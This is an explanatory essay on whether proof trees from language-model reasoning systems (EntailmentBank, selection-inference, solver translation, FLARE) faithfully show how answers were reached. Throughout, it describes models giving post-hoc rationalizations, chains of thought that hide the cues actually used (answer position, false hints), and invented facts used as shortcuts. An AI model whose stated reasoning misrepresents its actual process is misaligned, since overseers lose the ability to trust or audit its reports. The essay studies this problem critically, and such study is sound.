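# Do explicit proof trees guarantee faithful reasoning, or can they justify an answer already chosen?

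## What a proof tree shows and what it means for one to be faithful

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and can use this to answer questions in ordinary English. Usually it gives an answer without any reasoning that a reader could check. Since the early 2020s, several research groups have built systems around language models that also output a proof, which starts from statements taken as given (the premises) and reaches the answer through steps of inference. The hope is that the proof shows why the system answered as it did, but people who work on these systems disagree about whether it does.

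A proof tree, or entailment tree, chains several entailments together. Its leaves are the premises, its inner nodes are the intermediate conclusions, and its root is the statement it proves. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) uses the informal definition of entailment common in this field, under which premises entail a conclusion if a person who accepted the premises as true would reasonably conclude that the conclusion is true too. This is looser than deduction in formal logic.

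Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, give a small example. The question is which of four measures would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. Slightly reworded, the proof runs:

- Premise 1: A runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
- Premise 2: Airports have runways for airplanes.
- Premise 3: More pathways in an area usually mean less traffic congestion there.
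- Step 1, from premises 1 and 2: An airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
- Step 2, from step 1 and premise 3: More runways at an airport usually mean less traffic congestion there.

So the answer is to add runways. Anyone who doubts it can see where to press, which is probably premise 3.

### Valid, true, convincing, faithful

A proof is valid if every step follows from the statements it cites, whether or not those statements are true. Clark and colleagues give the example that if a magnet can pick up wooden objects, and a pencil is made of wood, then a magnet can pick up pencils. This step is valid even though its first premise is false.

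A step can also be bad when every statement in it is true. For example, "armor is made of metal and metal conducts heat, therefore armor conducts electricity" reaches a true conclusion, but conducting heat doesn't settle whether something conducts electricity. Clark and colleagues collected 3,000 single steps, good and bad, and asked four models to judge them. When all the statements in a step were true, GPT-4, the strongest of the four, accepted 92% of the good steps but rejected only 42% of the bad ones. It rejected 90% of the bad steps that contained a false statement. GPT-4 is long out of date, but this mistake, known as belief bias in the study of human reasoning, is a reason to be careful about using one model to check another's proof.

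Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of its input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking explanations accompany the right answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached them.

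Readers are poor at judging which earlier steps a later step depends on, even when they try. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took reasoning that two models had written for simple math problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence to see whether its meaning changed. Eighty people with university degrees then had to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal changed the later sentence's meaning. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one case, the meaning of "Each sprint is 60 meters" changed when "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was removed, but not when the earlier sentence giving the length of a sprint was removed.

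That test is somewhat harsh because it counts any change in what the model writes next, including a change of topic, not only a change in the facts it uses. It also used free-form text, not proofs. Still, a reader's sense that one step led to another seems to be weak evidence that it did so in the model.

Suppose a crude program answers the airport question by choosing the option that shares the most words with the premises. It chooses "Increasing the number of runways at the airport", largely because of the word "runways". If the program then prints "I chose the option with the most words in common", that explanation is faithful, even though it is unconvincing and doesn't prove anything.

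Now suppose a second program takes the chosen option and attaches the airport tree to it. The user receives a valid proof from true premises (granting the third), and most people would find it convincing. But the proof is not faithful, because the word-matching program would have given the same answer without the tree. This is post-hoc rationalization, which means producing reasoning to support an answer that was already settled. A reader could not detect it from the tree alone.

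People also make up explanations for their actions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of split-brain patients, in whom the language-dominant half of the brain made up explanations for actions that the other half had started, even though it had no access to the real cause.

Writing the reasoning before the answer doesn't guarantee that it is faithful either. In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) call an explanation post-hoc rationalization when a model produces it alongside or after the answer, so that the answer doesn't depend on it. They treat chain of thought, the free-form reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, as a borderline case because the reasoning comes first but the model doesn't have to use it.

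Some of the disagreement in this field is only about what "faithful" means. In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) call a proof faithful if the answer follows from it, which is closer to what logicians mean by valid. They reserve "valid chain of reasoning" for trees whose leaves are also true. Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its computations mirror the definition of logical validity. Neither definition quite matches Jacovi and Goldberg's causal sense, which is the one critics use when they say a proof may be unfaithful. A system is faithful by construction if its designers built it to compute the answer from the displayed reasoning.

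### Four conditions for faithfulness

Barez and colleagues give the most explicit account of what the causal sense requires. They consider an explanation faithful if it describes a correct "causal abstraction" of the model's computation, meaning a simplified description that may omit a great deal but correctly shows what depended on what. They break this into four conditions, which they wrote for chains of thought but which also apply to proof trees because they don't depend on the format.

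The steps must causally affect the answer. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the system did not use that step. In the airport tree, for example, we could replace premise 3 with its opposite, that more pathways mean more congestion. If the system still recommends more runways, it was not using premise 3.

The conclusion must also causally depend on the reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model works out the third side as 13 cm and adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32, the model may write out the same steps but take its final answer of 32 from the hint, without mentioning it.

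A complete explanation must disclose every critical cause, but it needn't list each internal operation. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Miles Turpin and others in which the correct option in a multiple-choice prompt was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, but their written reasoning never mentioned the position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

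The last condition is soundness, meaning that the reasoning meets the proper standard for its subject, such as logic or the law. (Logicians use "sound" differently, for a valid argument with true premises.) The paper is a bit inconsistent here. It grants that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but then calls all four conditions jointly necessary. The concession seems right, because if a system really did reason from a false rule and displayed that rule, the display would accurately describe its reasoning.

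 Bad reasoning, accurately reported, is still accurately reported.

Soundness is the only one of these conditions that a reader can check by reading the proof tree. Relevance, dependence and completeness concern the computation behind the tree, so testing them requires changing an input or a step and observing the effect on the answer. A tidy proof therefore gives the most assurance about soundness, which has the least to do with faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgment at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

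They also doubt that all-or-nothing faithfulness is attainable, and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. A design whose structure alone guaranteed faithfulness would therefore be very valuable.

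### EntailmentBank, where the answer comes first

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) made proof trees a standard research task, and it is also the clearest case of proofs built for known answers. It introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions. Three trained annotators wrote the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each question. They started with the question, its correct answer and a pool of possibly relevant facts, and worked up from the facts to a conclusion that answered the question. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps.

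Dalvi and colleagues then trained a language model, EntailmentWriter, to produce such trees. Its input is a hypothesis, which is the question and its answer rolled into one declarative sentence, along with the question and answer themselves and a set of numbered facts. Its output is the tree, written as a line of code-like text. In that notation the airport tree would read:

`sent1 & sent2 -> int1: an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes; sent3 & int1 -> hypot`

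Here "sent" marks a supplied fact, "int" an intermediate conclusion that the model writes out in words, and "hypot" the hypothesis. For the final conclusion, the model writes only a label that points back to the sentence it received at the start. A finished tree therefore ends in the supplied answer whether the reasoning is good or bad, so the tree cannot have produced that answer.

Given exactly the right facts, EntailmentWriter matched the annotators' tree in every respect 35% of the time. This fell to 26% with 15 to 20 irrelevant facts mixed in, and to 3% when the system had to retrieve the facts from a large corpus. The automatic scoring was too strict, since one set of facts often allows several correct trees. Human raters accepted 58% of the 50 trees they reviewed from the easiest setting.

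In 47% of the faulty steps that Dalvi and colleagues examined, the conclusion didn't follow from the cited sentences, because the model had drawn on something elsewhere in its input, which includes the answer. In one tree, about compression waves, the model wrote the final conclusion where an intermediate one belonged and then derived it again. Creswell and Shanahan found that EntailmentWriter often "cheats" on a different set of logic problems, making a last inference that helps to answer the question but does not follow from the statements selected for it.

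A generator of this kind will also produce a proof for a false answer. To get examples of bad proofs, Tafjord and colleagues took an early version of their system, trained only on correct proofs, switched off its checks, and gave it the wrong options from EntailmentBank's questions. For the claim that a rabbit has six legs, it produced a valid step from the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs.

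None of this means EntailmentBank failed at its main purpose, which was to show how an answer follows from known facts. A teacher's worked solution does the same, even if the teacher looked up the answer. But Dalvi and colleagues also hoped that such trees would help people understand and debug a system's reasoning. The trees can do that only if they are connected to whatever produced the answer, and EntailmentWriter's trees are not.

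A system can start from a claim without having already decided whether it is true. *Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) tests a later system on EntailmentBank. GPT-4o breaks a given claim into smaller ones, and a model then scores each smaller claim against retrieved evidence. The system uses these scores in deciding whether to accept the original claim.

### Three designs and three positions

Three designs try to derive the answer from the proof. In selection-inference, one model picks the premises and a second model, which is not given the question, draws the conclusion. In translation to a solver, a language model rewrites the problem in logic or code and a conventional program computes the answer by fixed rules. In proof search, the system tries to prove each candidate answer and returns the one with the best-scoring proof.

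Many of the designers hold that the structure guarantees faithfulness, at least under stated assumptions, because if the answer can come only from the displayed steps, those steps are its cause. Critics reply that the structure only moves the hidden decision. Something still has to choose the premises, write the translation or guide the search, and the answer may already be settled at that stage. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating a model's supposed interpretability by design as a claim until someone has tested it.

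On the remaining view, validity is enough. A reader who can check the premises and steps of the airport tree has good grounds for the answer, however the system found it. Barez and colleagues describe a medical version of this view, which they don't fully share. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data and then explain it with textbook medicine, and the explanation would still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. They worry that it could also hide systematic errors that show up only when someone examines how the model actually reached the diagnosis.

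## The case for the guarantee: separating the choice of premises from the inference

One way to stop a system from writing a proof for an answer it has already picked is to hide the question from the part that writes the conclusions. Creswell and colleagues at DeepMind built selection-inference on this idea in 2022. In their method, a model called the selector picks the premises, and a second model, called the inference model, draws the conclusions without receiving the question.

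### The loop

The system starts with a question and a context, which is a list of statements that should contain everything needed for the answer, often mixed with irrelevant ones. It then repeats three operations:

- `selection = Select(question, context)`
- `new fact = Infer(selection)`
- `context = context + new fact`

In the airport example, the selector receives the question, its four answer options and the three premises, and picks the two about runways. The inference model receives only these two premises and combines them into one sentence. The program adds this sentence to the context as a fourth statement, and in the next round the selector can pick it together with the premise about congestion.

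The argument for the guarantee rests on the second operation, inference, which doesn't receive the question. An inference model given only two sentences about runways has no information about whether the user wants to reduce congestion, cut noise or buy a ticket, so it can't slant its conclusion toward the answer the question calls for. Creswell and colleagues say that the system "cannot bypass the selection to compute its answer", which is why they call the resulting sequence of steps (the trace) causal.

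Both components were the same 7-billion-parameter language model, with no special training and five worked examples in each prompt. At first the selector wrote out its chosen facts freely, and it often made them up. This would defeat the purpose, since a selector that can write any premise can write one that yields any answer. So Creswell and colleagues restricted it to statements already in the context. Their program calculates the probability the model assigns to each statement as the next piece of text, takes the most probable one, and repeats this until the selection is complete.

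Chain of thought has no such restriction. In one puzzle that Creswell and colleagues gave to a model, Greg is a white frog, Brian is a green rhino and Julius is a frog of unknown color. The model wrote that Brian is a frog, that Brian is green, and that Julius is therefore green. A selector that can only point to statements in the context could not have introduced the false premise that Brian is a frog.

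In a similar puzzle, Brian and Bernhard are white rhinos, Greg is a green rhino, and the question is what color Julius the rhino is. The selector picked the statements about Greg, and the inference model concluded that Julius is green. A reader can see that the answer came from Greg and may decide not to trust it, which is an advantage over a system that prints only "green". But the trace doesn't show why the selector picked the one green rhino over the two white ones. That choice decided the answer, so the trace is missing a critical cause under the completeness condition of Barez and colleagues.

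On ten sets of logic problems, selection-inference got 59% right on average, compared with 41% for the same model with chain of thought and 44% for a model forty times larger with chain of thought. The smaller model got 3% when answering directly, mostly because the scoring required the exact wording of the answer. It got 57% when it only had to choose from a list of options.

This first version could not decide when to stop, so it ran for a fixed number of steps and took the last conclusion as its answer. On true-or-false puzzles, it answered "true" if one of its conclusions matched the statement in question and "false" otherwise. An answer of "false" could therefore mean either that the system had proved the opposite, or that it had proved nothing relevant and had no proof for its answer.

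### Labels, the halter and the search

Three months later, Creswell and Shanahan published a fuller system that closed this gap. They trained 7-billion-parameter models for the separate jobs instead of relying on prompts. The training proofs came from EntailmentBank and from ProofWriter, a collection of artificial puzzles about people and animals. A typical ProofWriter puzzle has rules such as "If someone is kind then they are rough", facts such as "Gary is kind", and a statement to judge true or false.

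Each component was trained on its own, and the whole system was never trained for accuracy on final answers. This helps the case for the guarantee, because training on final answers would push a selector toward whichever sentences lead the inference model to the expected answer, whether or not those sentences support it.

In this version, the selector writes only labels, such as "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1", and ordinary code replaces each label with the statement it stands for. This is much faster than scoring every statement in the context and has the same effect, because a label can only point to a statement that exists.

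After each conclusion, a component called the halter decides whether to stop. It first receives the question and the latest conclusion, followed by "Do you know the answer?" If it outputs "No", the loop continues for up to a set number of rounds, after which the system outputs "Unknown". If it outputs "Yes", it receives the latest conclusion and the answer options, without the rest of the question, and picks the option that matches the conclusion most closely. Leaving out the question is meant to make the halter rely on the conclusion, not on what the language model learned about the topic in training.

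The halter's answer doesn't always follow from the trace's conclusion. One question asks which type of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator, and the options combine moist or dry with warm or cool. The last conclusion in the trace was that an air mass formed close to the ocean would be warm. The halter correctly answered "moist and warm", but the conclusion didn't mention moisture. The halter must have added that itself, probably because oceans are wet. In another case, the trace concluded that more specialized cells in the body mean more destroyed microbes, and the halter chose the option that these cells create recessive genes in the microbes. When Creswell and Shanahan gave the halter the dataset's own correct proofs, it still chose the wrong option for 11% of EntailmentBank questions. It made almost no errors on ProofWriter, where it only has to compare the conclusion with the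 statement in question.

The last addition is a search over many possible traces. The selector samples from the choices it rates as likely, so repeated runs can produce different proofs. Another model, the value function, takes the context, the question and the steps so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. A step counts as correct if it follows logically and lies on the shortest known proof. To make incorrect examples for training, Creswell and Shanahan took a correct step, replaced one of its premises with a random statement from the context, and had the inference model draw a conclusion from the altered premises.

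The system uses these scores in a beam search. It generates P candidates for the opening step and keeps the best B. It then generates P continuations of each, which gives B × P traces, and again keeps the best B. It repeats this until every remaining trace has halted. The search helped most on long proofs, raising accuracy from 38% to 63% on ProofWriter puzzles that need five steps.

With all the parts in place, the inputs are as follows. For multiple-choice questions, "question" includes the options.

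| Component | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | Question, context, earlier conclusions | Labels of the chosen statements |
| Inference model | The chosen statements only | One new conclusion |
| Halter, deciding whether to stop | Question, latest conclusion | "Yes" or "No" |
| Halter, answering a multiple-choice question | Latest conclusion, answer options | One of the options |
| Value function | Question, context, steps so far | A score for the latest step |

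Creswell and Shanahan point out that, of the systems they compare, only theirs has no direct link from the question to the answer. But the question still affects the answer indirectly, by influencing which premises enter the proof, when the proof ends, and which of several proofs the search keeps.

### Connected traces and valid traces

Creswell and Shanahan want a reasoning trace to be valid. They define a reasoning step as a pair (s, i), where s is a set of selected statements and i is the conclusion. A trace is a context C together with a sequence of steps. It is connected if every selected statement is either in C or the conclusion of an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and each i follows logically from its s.

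The airport trace is connected because the first step uses two premises from the context, and the second uses the remaining premise and the first step's conclusion. If the second step had concluded that more runways cause rain, the trace would still be connected but not valid.

The structure ensures that the steps connect, but not that each inference is valid. Creswell and Shanahan say their system produces valid traces on the assumption that the inference model draws correct conclusions. They argue that hiding the question from that model makes the assumption more likely to hold, because the model can't then fit its conclusions to an answer.

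The enforcement nearly eliminated invented facts. On EntailmentBank questions with irrelevant facts mixed in, selection-inference used invented facts in none of the problems, while a model of the same size that wrote a whole proof and then an answer did so in 60%. On the easier version, without irrelevant facts, the rates were 1% and 10%, and the 1% probably came from badly formatted labels that a filter could catch.

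However, a trace can be connected without separating the selector from the inference model. EntailmentWriter, which writes the whole tree at once, also cites premises by label, and it invented facts in 3% of the easier problems and none of the harder ones. On ProofWriter, even the models that were free to invent facts learned from their training data not to, and none did so in more than 4% of problems at any depth. The separation is supposed to make the inferences correct.

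For the 2023 version of their paper on the original, prompted system, Creswell and colleagues checked this by hand. Two of them read 50 traces for each of five tasks from bAbI, a set of toy problems about people moving between rooms and the habits of animals. The selected statements were in the context every time, by construction. The share of correct inferences varied enormously:

| Task | Correct inferences, selection-inference | Correct inferences, chain of thought |
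|---|---|---|
| Simple deduction | 100% | 68% |
| Location, one supporting fact | 96% | 52% |
| Guessing a rule from examples | 58% | 52% |
| Location, two supporting facts | 24% | 16% |
| Location, three supporting facts | 2% | 2% |

Selection-inference did at least as well as chain of thought on every task. But its inferences were almost always correct on some tasks and almost never correct on another, even though the steps were perfectly connected in both cases. Correctness depends on how good the language model is at each step.

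Training helped a lot. Creswell and Shanahan's inference model produced the expected conclusion at least 99.9% of the time on ProofWriter and 64% of the time on EntailmentBank. The EntailmentBank figure comes from an automatic similarity measure that probably rejects some good paraphrases.

Those figures apply only to cases where the inference model received the right premises. Its training examples also all came from correct proofs, so it was never trained on premises from which nothing useful follows. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the selector chose the rule "If someone is red and kind then they are smart" and selected the fact that Gary is kind twice, but it selected nothing stating that Gary is red. The inference model still concluded that Gary is smart, which was the right answer, though the dataset's proof needs six steps to reach it.

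The value function is supposed to weed out such traces, and it gave this one a very low score, but it doesn't seem reliable. Creswell and Shanahan print the ten ProofWriter traces with the highest scores and the five with the lowest. Three of the top ten contain a step that doesn't follow, while four of the bottom five are valid. One of the faulty steps uses a rule about anything that is green and needs the mouse. The selector chose the facts that the dog is green and that the bald eagle needs the mouse, and the inference model applied the rule as if both facts were about the same animal. All three faulty traces end in the right answer, so measuring final-answer accuracy would not reveal the errors.

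Other printed traces support the design. Two of the puzzles have the same context but opposite questions, whether the cow likes the cow and whether the cow does not like the cow. The system produced the same three valid steps for both, so the wording of the question did not change the proof. Both proofs concluded that the cow likes the cow, and the halter answered "true" to one question and "false" to the other. EntailmentWriter, by contrast, made an invalid inference on a ProofWriter question about whether the dog does not chase the dog. Its last step cited a rule that nice things chase the cow and the statement that the dog chases the cow, then concluded, "the dog does not chase the dog". That conclusion repeats the question's wording and does not follow from the two premises.

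Creswell and Shanahan say that their inference model can't cheat in this way. That seems right, since nothing in the two premises could have suggested a dog that does or doesn't chase itself. In Gary's case, however, the unsupported conclusion was already written in the rule that the selector chose, so the inference model could reach it without seeing the question.

### Taking the right context away

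Creswell and Shanahan also tested whether the system uses its context. If it does, it should do badly when the context is useless. For EntailmentBank, they gave each question the context of another question chosen at random. For ProofWriter, they kept the rules needed for the proof but removed the facts, so no valid proof was possible. They compared selection-inference, without the search, with two models of the same size that had access to the question throughout. One wrote a proof and then an answer, and the other was EntailmentWriter with an answer added at the end. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

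| System | EntailmentBank, random context | EntailmentBank, right context | ProofWriter, facts removed | ProofWriter, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference | 9.4 | 72.4 | 29.5 | 78.3 |
| Proof, then answer | 30.0 | 64.6 | 61.2 | 65.4 |
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 23.0 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 53.5 |

Selection-inference gained 63.0 points on EntailmentBank when the right context was restored, while the other two gained 34.6 and 27.0. On ProofWriter, selection-inference gained 48.8 points when the facts were restored, while the other two gained 4.3 and 0.1. Creswell and Shanahan conclude that theirs is the only one of the three that reliably uses its reasoning to answer ProofWriter questions.

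The comparison is uneven because selection-inference could answer "Unknown" and the other two systems could not. The EntailmentBank questions generally have four options, so guessing gets about 25% of them right. With a random context, the other systems scored 30.0% and 23.0%, which is close to that rate, and Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that these scores may reflect chance as well as cheating. A system that guessed on 38% of the questions and declined the rest would score about 9.4%. Selection-inference therefore scored low mostly because it declined to answer when it lacked relevant information. That is a good property, but the other two systems had no chance to show it.

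Guessing gets 50% on ProofWriter. EntailmentWriter scored only 53.5% even with the complete context, so its gain of 0.1 points probably means that it couldn't solve the puzzles. The model that wrote a proof and then an answer is a better example of a shortcut, because it got 61.2% without any facts, clearly above chance. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that it may have looked for a rule whose conclusion resembled the statement in question.

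Selection-inference may have benefited from something similar. With the facts removed, it answered "Unknown", the only justified answer, in 69.7% of cases. In the other 30.3%, it answered "true" or "false", and about 97% of those answers were right (29.5% of all cases), although no valid proof of them existed. Luck can't explain such a high rate, and the most likely explanation is that the rules revealed the answer. Only the rules needed for the proof were left, and the conclusion of the last one either matches the statement in question or contradicts it. The selector only had to pick that rule, and the inference model, as in Gary's case, only had to write out its conclusion without checking the conditions.

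Even with these reservations, the tests establish that the answers of selection-inference depend heavily on the context, but not when the answer was settled. Suppose that the selector in the airport example settled on more runways as soon as it received the question, because its language model had learned that much from its training text. It could still get this answer from the inference model, which doesn't receive the question, only through its choice of sentences. It could succeed with the three airport premises, but it would fail with a random context about camels. A selector that had settled nothing in advance would fail there too, so the same drop in accuracy would appear in both cases.

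All of these experiments date from 2022 and used models that were small even then. A current model would probably make far fewer mistakes like the one about Gary, which strengthens the assumption that the inferences are correct. But it would also be more likely to know the answer to a grade-school science question before selecting its premises.

### A test on a larger model

At the end of 2022, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, ran an outside test on a much larger model, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They compared the prompted version of selection-inference, chain of thought and their own method. Their results support the complaint about chain of thought. When they read the reasoning for 50 five-step ProofWriter puzzles that chain of thought had answered correctly, they found that only 28% of the proofs were correct. In 48% of the cases, the model had made up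 facts or rules, which mostly served as shortcuts to the right answer.

Kazemi and colleagues also say that modular systems such as selection-inference are immune to misleading correlations between a puzzle and its answer, such as one between the number of rules and the answer "true". They argue that no single component turns the whole puzzle into an answer. That is plausible, but they checked proofs by hand only for chain of thought and their own method. The selector does receive the whole puzzle, and the missing-facts test suggests that some correlations still affect the results.

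Selection-inference did poorly in their comparison. On five-step problems from another artificial dataset, it did worse than a program that always gives the more common answer. Its success rate fell with each further step, because every new conclusion lengthens the list the selector has to choose from. Creswell and colleagues had also named the selector as the usual point of failure. Kazemi and colleagues looked at ProofWriter puzzles for which a proof existed but selection-inference had found none. Its five conclusions were all different in only 29% of these cases, and in 7% it had drawn the same conclusion five times.

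## The case for the guarantee: translating the problem for a solver

Selection-inference relies on a language model to draw each conclusion, so a step may not follow from its premises, as in Gary's case. Translating the problem for a solver avoids this. The language model, here called the formalizer, only writes the translation, and the solver, a conventional program, does all the inference.

Two papers made this design popular. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used it for math problems, general-knowledge questions, family relationships and plans for a kitchen robot. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, used it for logic puzzles.

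### One puzzle in two stages

Pan and colleagues give the formalizer a few worked examples to show the format. One of them is about a station wagon, a convertible and a minivan. The station wagon is the oldest, the minivan is newer than the convertible, and the question is which statement about the second-newest vehicle is true. Slightly simplified, the translation is:

```
1 = oldest, 3 = newest
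station_wagon, convertible, minivan: each 1, 2 or 3

station_wagon == 1
minivan > convertible
AllDifferent(station_wagon, convertible, minivan)

A) station_wagon == 2
B) convertible == 2
C) minivan == 2
```

The formalizer can write all of this without working out where the convertible goes, because the solver does that. There are 27 ways to give each vehicle a number from 1 to 3. The first constraint leaves nine of them, the second leaves three, and the third leaves one, in which the convertible is number 2. A simple rule then matches this result to option B.

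Lyu and colleagues' programs also contain comments in ordinary English that split the question into smaller ones and note which ones depend on others. The solver ignores these comments.

### What the solver guarantees

If P is the program and S is the solver, the answer is A = S(P). The solver is deterministic and receives only P, so P alone determines A. The question can affect the answer only through what the formalizer writes.

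We can easily check this by editing the program. If we change `minivan > convertible` to `minivan < convertible`, the solver returns option C. Chain of thought doesn't give this assurance, as Barez and colleagues' triangle example showed. A solver that adds the triangle's three sides returns 30 regardless of the false hint, unless the formalizer has written the hint into the program.

The guarantee doesn't prevent the formalizer from choosing an answer before it writes the program. Lyu and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not claim the translation stage is interpretable, and they later call it "still opaque". If the formalizer had settled on the convertible in advance and simply written `print("B")`, the program would still be the only cause of the answer, but it would contain no reasoning. This is a realistic worry, since Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found in *Solver-Like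 Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* that formalizers often solve the problem before translating it.

Some designers still claim much more. *SymbolLKG* (2026) calls its solver's output "a rigorous formal proof" and promises a level of trust that chain of thought alone cannot reach. But the solver proves only that the answer follows from the program, not that the language model translated the problem into that program correctly.

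This matters most when the question doesn't include the facts needed to answer it. For "Would a pear sink in water?", Lyu and colleagues' formalizer supplies the densities of a pear and of water from what it learned in training, and the solver compares them. The answer therefore depends on how the formalizer arrived at those numbers. A formalizer could even alter a premise to produce a particular answer.

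A false premise can also lead to a right answer. Asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the system correctly answered "True", but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. Lyu and colleagues hired people to check reasoning that led to correct answers. The raters judged 67% of the reasoning fully correct on the set of yes-or-no questions that includes this one, compared with 92% on math problems.

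The guarantee also doesn't cover the English comments, which are the only part many users can read. Nothing forces the comments to match the code. For math problems, Lyu and colleagues tested two rules requiring the code to use exactly the earlier results that the comments named. Enforcing these rules usually lowered accuracy, by up to 5.4 points when they applied both.

*Moxia* (2026), a system for math problems, closes this gap. Each of its solving routines records the steps it performs, and a separate component turns the record into prose. That component contains no language model and has no access to the problem, so it can't add a step. In one counting problem, the language model supplied only two numbers, and the routine that computed the answer supplied all the mathematics in the explanation. This design probably makes the system less flexible, since someone has to write a routine for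 each kind of problem.

### When the translation is wrong or does not run

Pan and colleagues promise faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". They need this condition to promise that the answer is right for the original problem, which requires a faithful formalization, meaning a translation that keeps the meaning of the original text. The condition is unnecessary for faithfulness in the causal sense, because a wrong program still causes the wrong answer it produces.

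One of their failures is on a problem about five golfers, in which Dan finished second and above Eve. GPT-4 wrote `Dan > Eve`, but first place was numbered 1, so this put Eve ahead of Dan. Eve then had to be first, which ruled out the correct answer, that she finished third.

Anyone who compares the program with the text can find this mistake, which is an advantage over an answer with no program. The solver can't detect it because the mistranslated constraints don't contradict each other. Pan and colleagues also sent the solver's error messages back to the formalizer so it could revise its program, but this mainly helps with programs that don't run. On a set of logic problems written by experts, revision raised the share of GPT-4's programs that ran from 80% to 86%, but the accuracy of those that ran stayed at about 80%.

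If a program doesn't run, the solver returns no answer, and Pan and colleagues' system falls back on chain of thought. Programs rarely failed to run on artificial puzzles. But on questions from the US law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's programs ran before revision, and 60% of those gave the right answer. The system's overall accuracy was 43%, so more than half of its right answers must have come from chain of thought, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

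Voting weakens the guarantee in a less obvious way. In one setup, Lyu and colleagues generated 40 programs for each question, ran them, and kept the most common answer. Any program that gave this answer does compute it, but the system chose the answer because it won the vote, and a user who sees only one program can't know that.

### Why higher accuracy is not evidence of faithfulness

Both papers reported large gains over chain of thought, though not on every test. Lyu and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and got 72% right on a standard set of grade-school math problems, compared with 63% for chain of thought. On the yes-or-no questions, they got 63%, compared with 73% for chain of thought. Pan and colleagues used GPT-4 and got 88% on puzzles like the one about the vehicles, compared with 75% for chain of thought. On one set of artificial deduction problems, they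 got 83%, while chain of thought got 99%.

Lyu and colleagues see "a strong synergy" between faithfulness and accuracy. A simpler explanation for the accuracy gain is that the solver was better at arithmetic than the language models of the time. When they had Codex write the same kind of program but also predict the result itself, its accuracy on the grade-school problems fell from 72% to 22%. This drop shows that the solver was useful, but not why the formalizer wrote the programs it did. A formalizer could score 100% by solving every problem first and then writing a program that only prints the answer.

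The advantage has also shrunk as language models have improved. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on three kinds of planning problem and on logic puzzles. Writing a program was less accurate than answering directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the faulty translations examined had a wrongly stated constraint, such as a start time treated as an end time. Accuracy does not measure faithfulness, however, since the advantage shrank while the link between program and answer stayed the same as in 2023.

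Training for accuracy can even remove the reasoning from the program. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a small model to solve grade-school math problems with Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They rewarded it for right answers and correct formatting. Their most accurate version got 89.9% right, but only 1.6% of its programs met a fairly low standard for logical structure. The model did its reasoning in prose and left Prolog only the final calculation, so the solver's guarantee covered only that calculation.

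Mellgren and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and programs that people can audit, but their results suggest that the trade-off can be small. A version that they also rewarded for structure and prompted to review its own reasoning got 87.7% right, and 91.5% of its programs met the standard.

### Letting the language model run the program

Many questions are hard to put into code. *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?" In the paper's system, a language model writes a plan and then a Prolog program, but no solver runs the program. Instead, the same model writes out a simulated run of the program, including dead ends, and then gives an answer.

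The program therefore doesn't have to run, and the model can use common sense where the code is vague. This helps models that are bad at writing code. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored zero on six of nine test sets with Lyu and colleagues' method, probably because its programs failed to run. With FLARE, it scored between 37% and 96% on all nine, though ordinary chain of thought beat FLARE on four of them.

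FLARE gives up the guarantee. The model sees the question, the plan, the code and the simulated run when it writes its final answer, so it can ignore any of them. The simulated runs also often included facts and relations that did not appear in the code. Arakelyan and colleagues put the rate at 49% for GPT-3.5 and 63% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers measure faithfulness instead of guaranteeing it. About two thirds of the programs ran, and for these they compared the text of the simulated run with that of Prolog's real run. They acknowledge that a perfect match would be equivalent to executing the program. Models with closer matches also tended to answer more accurately, which the researchers present as evidence that faithful reasoning improves performance, though a stronger model would probably do better at both simulating the run and answering the question.

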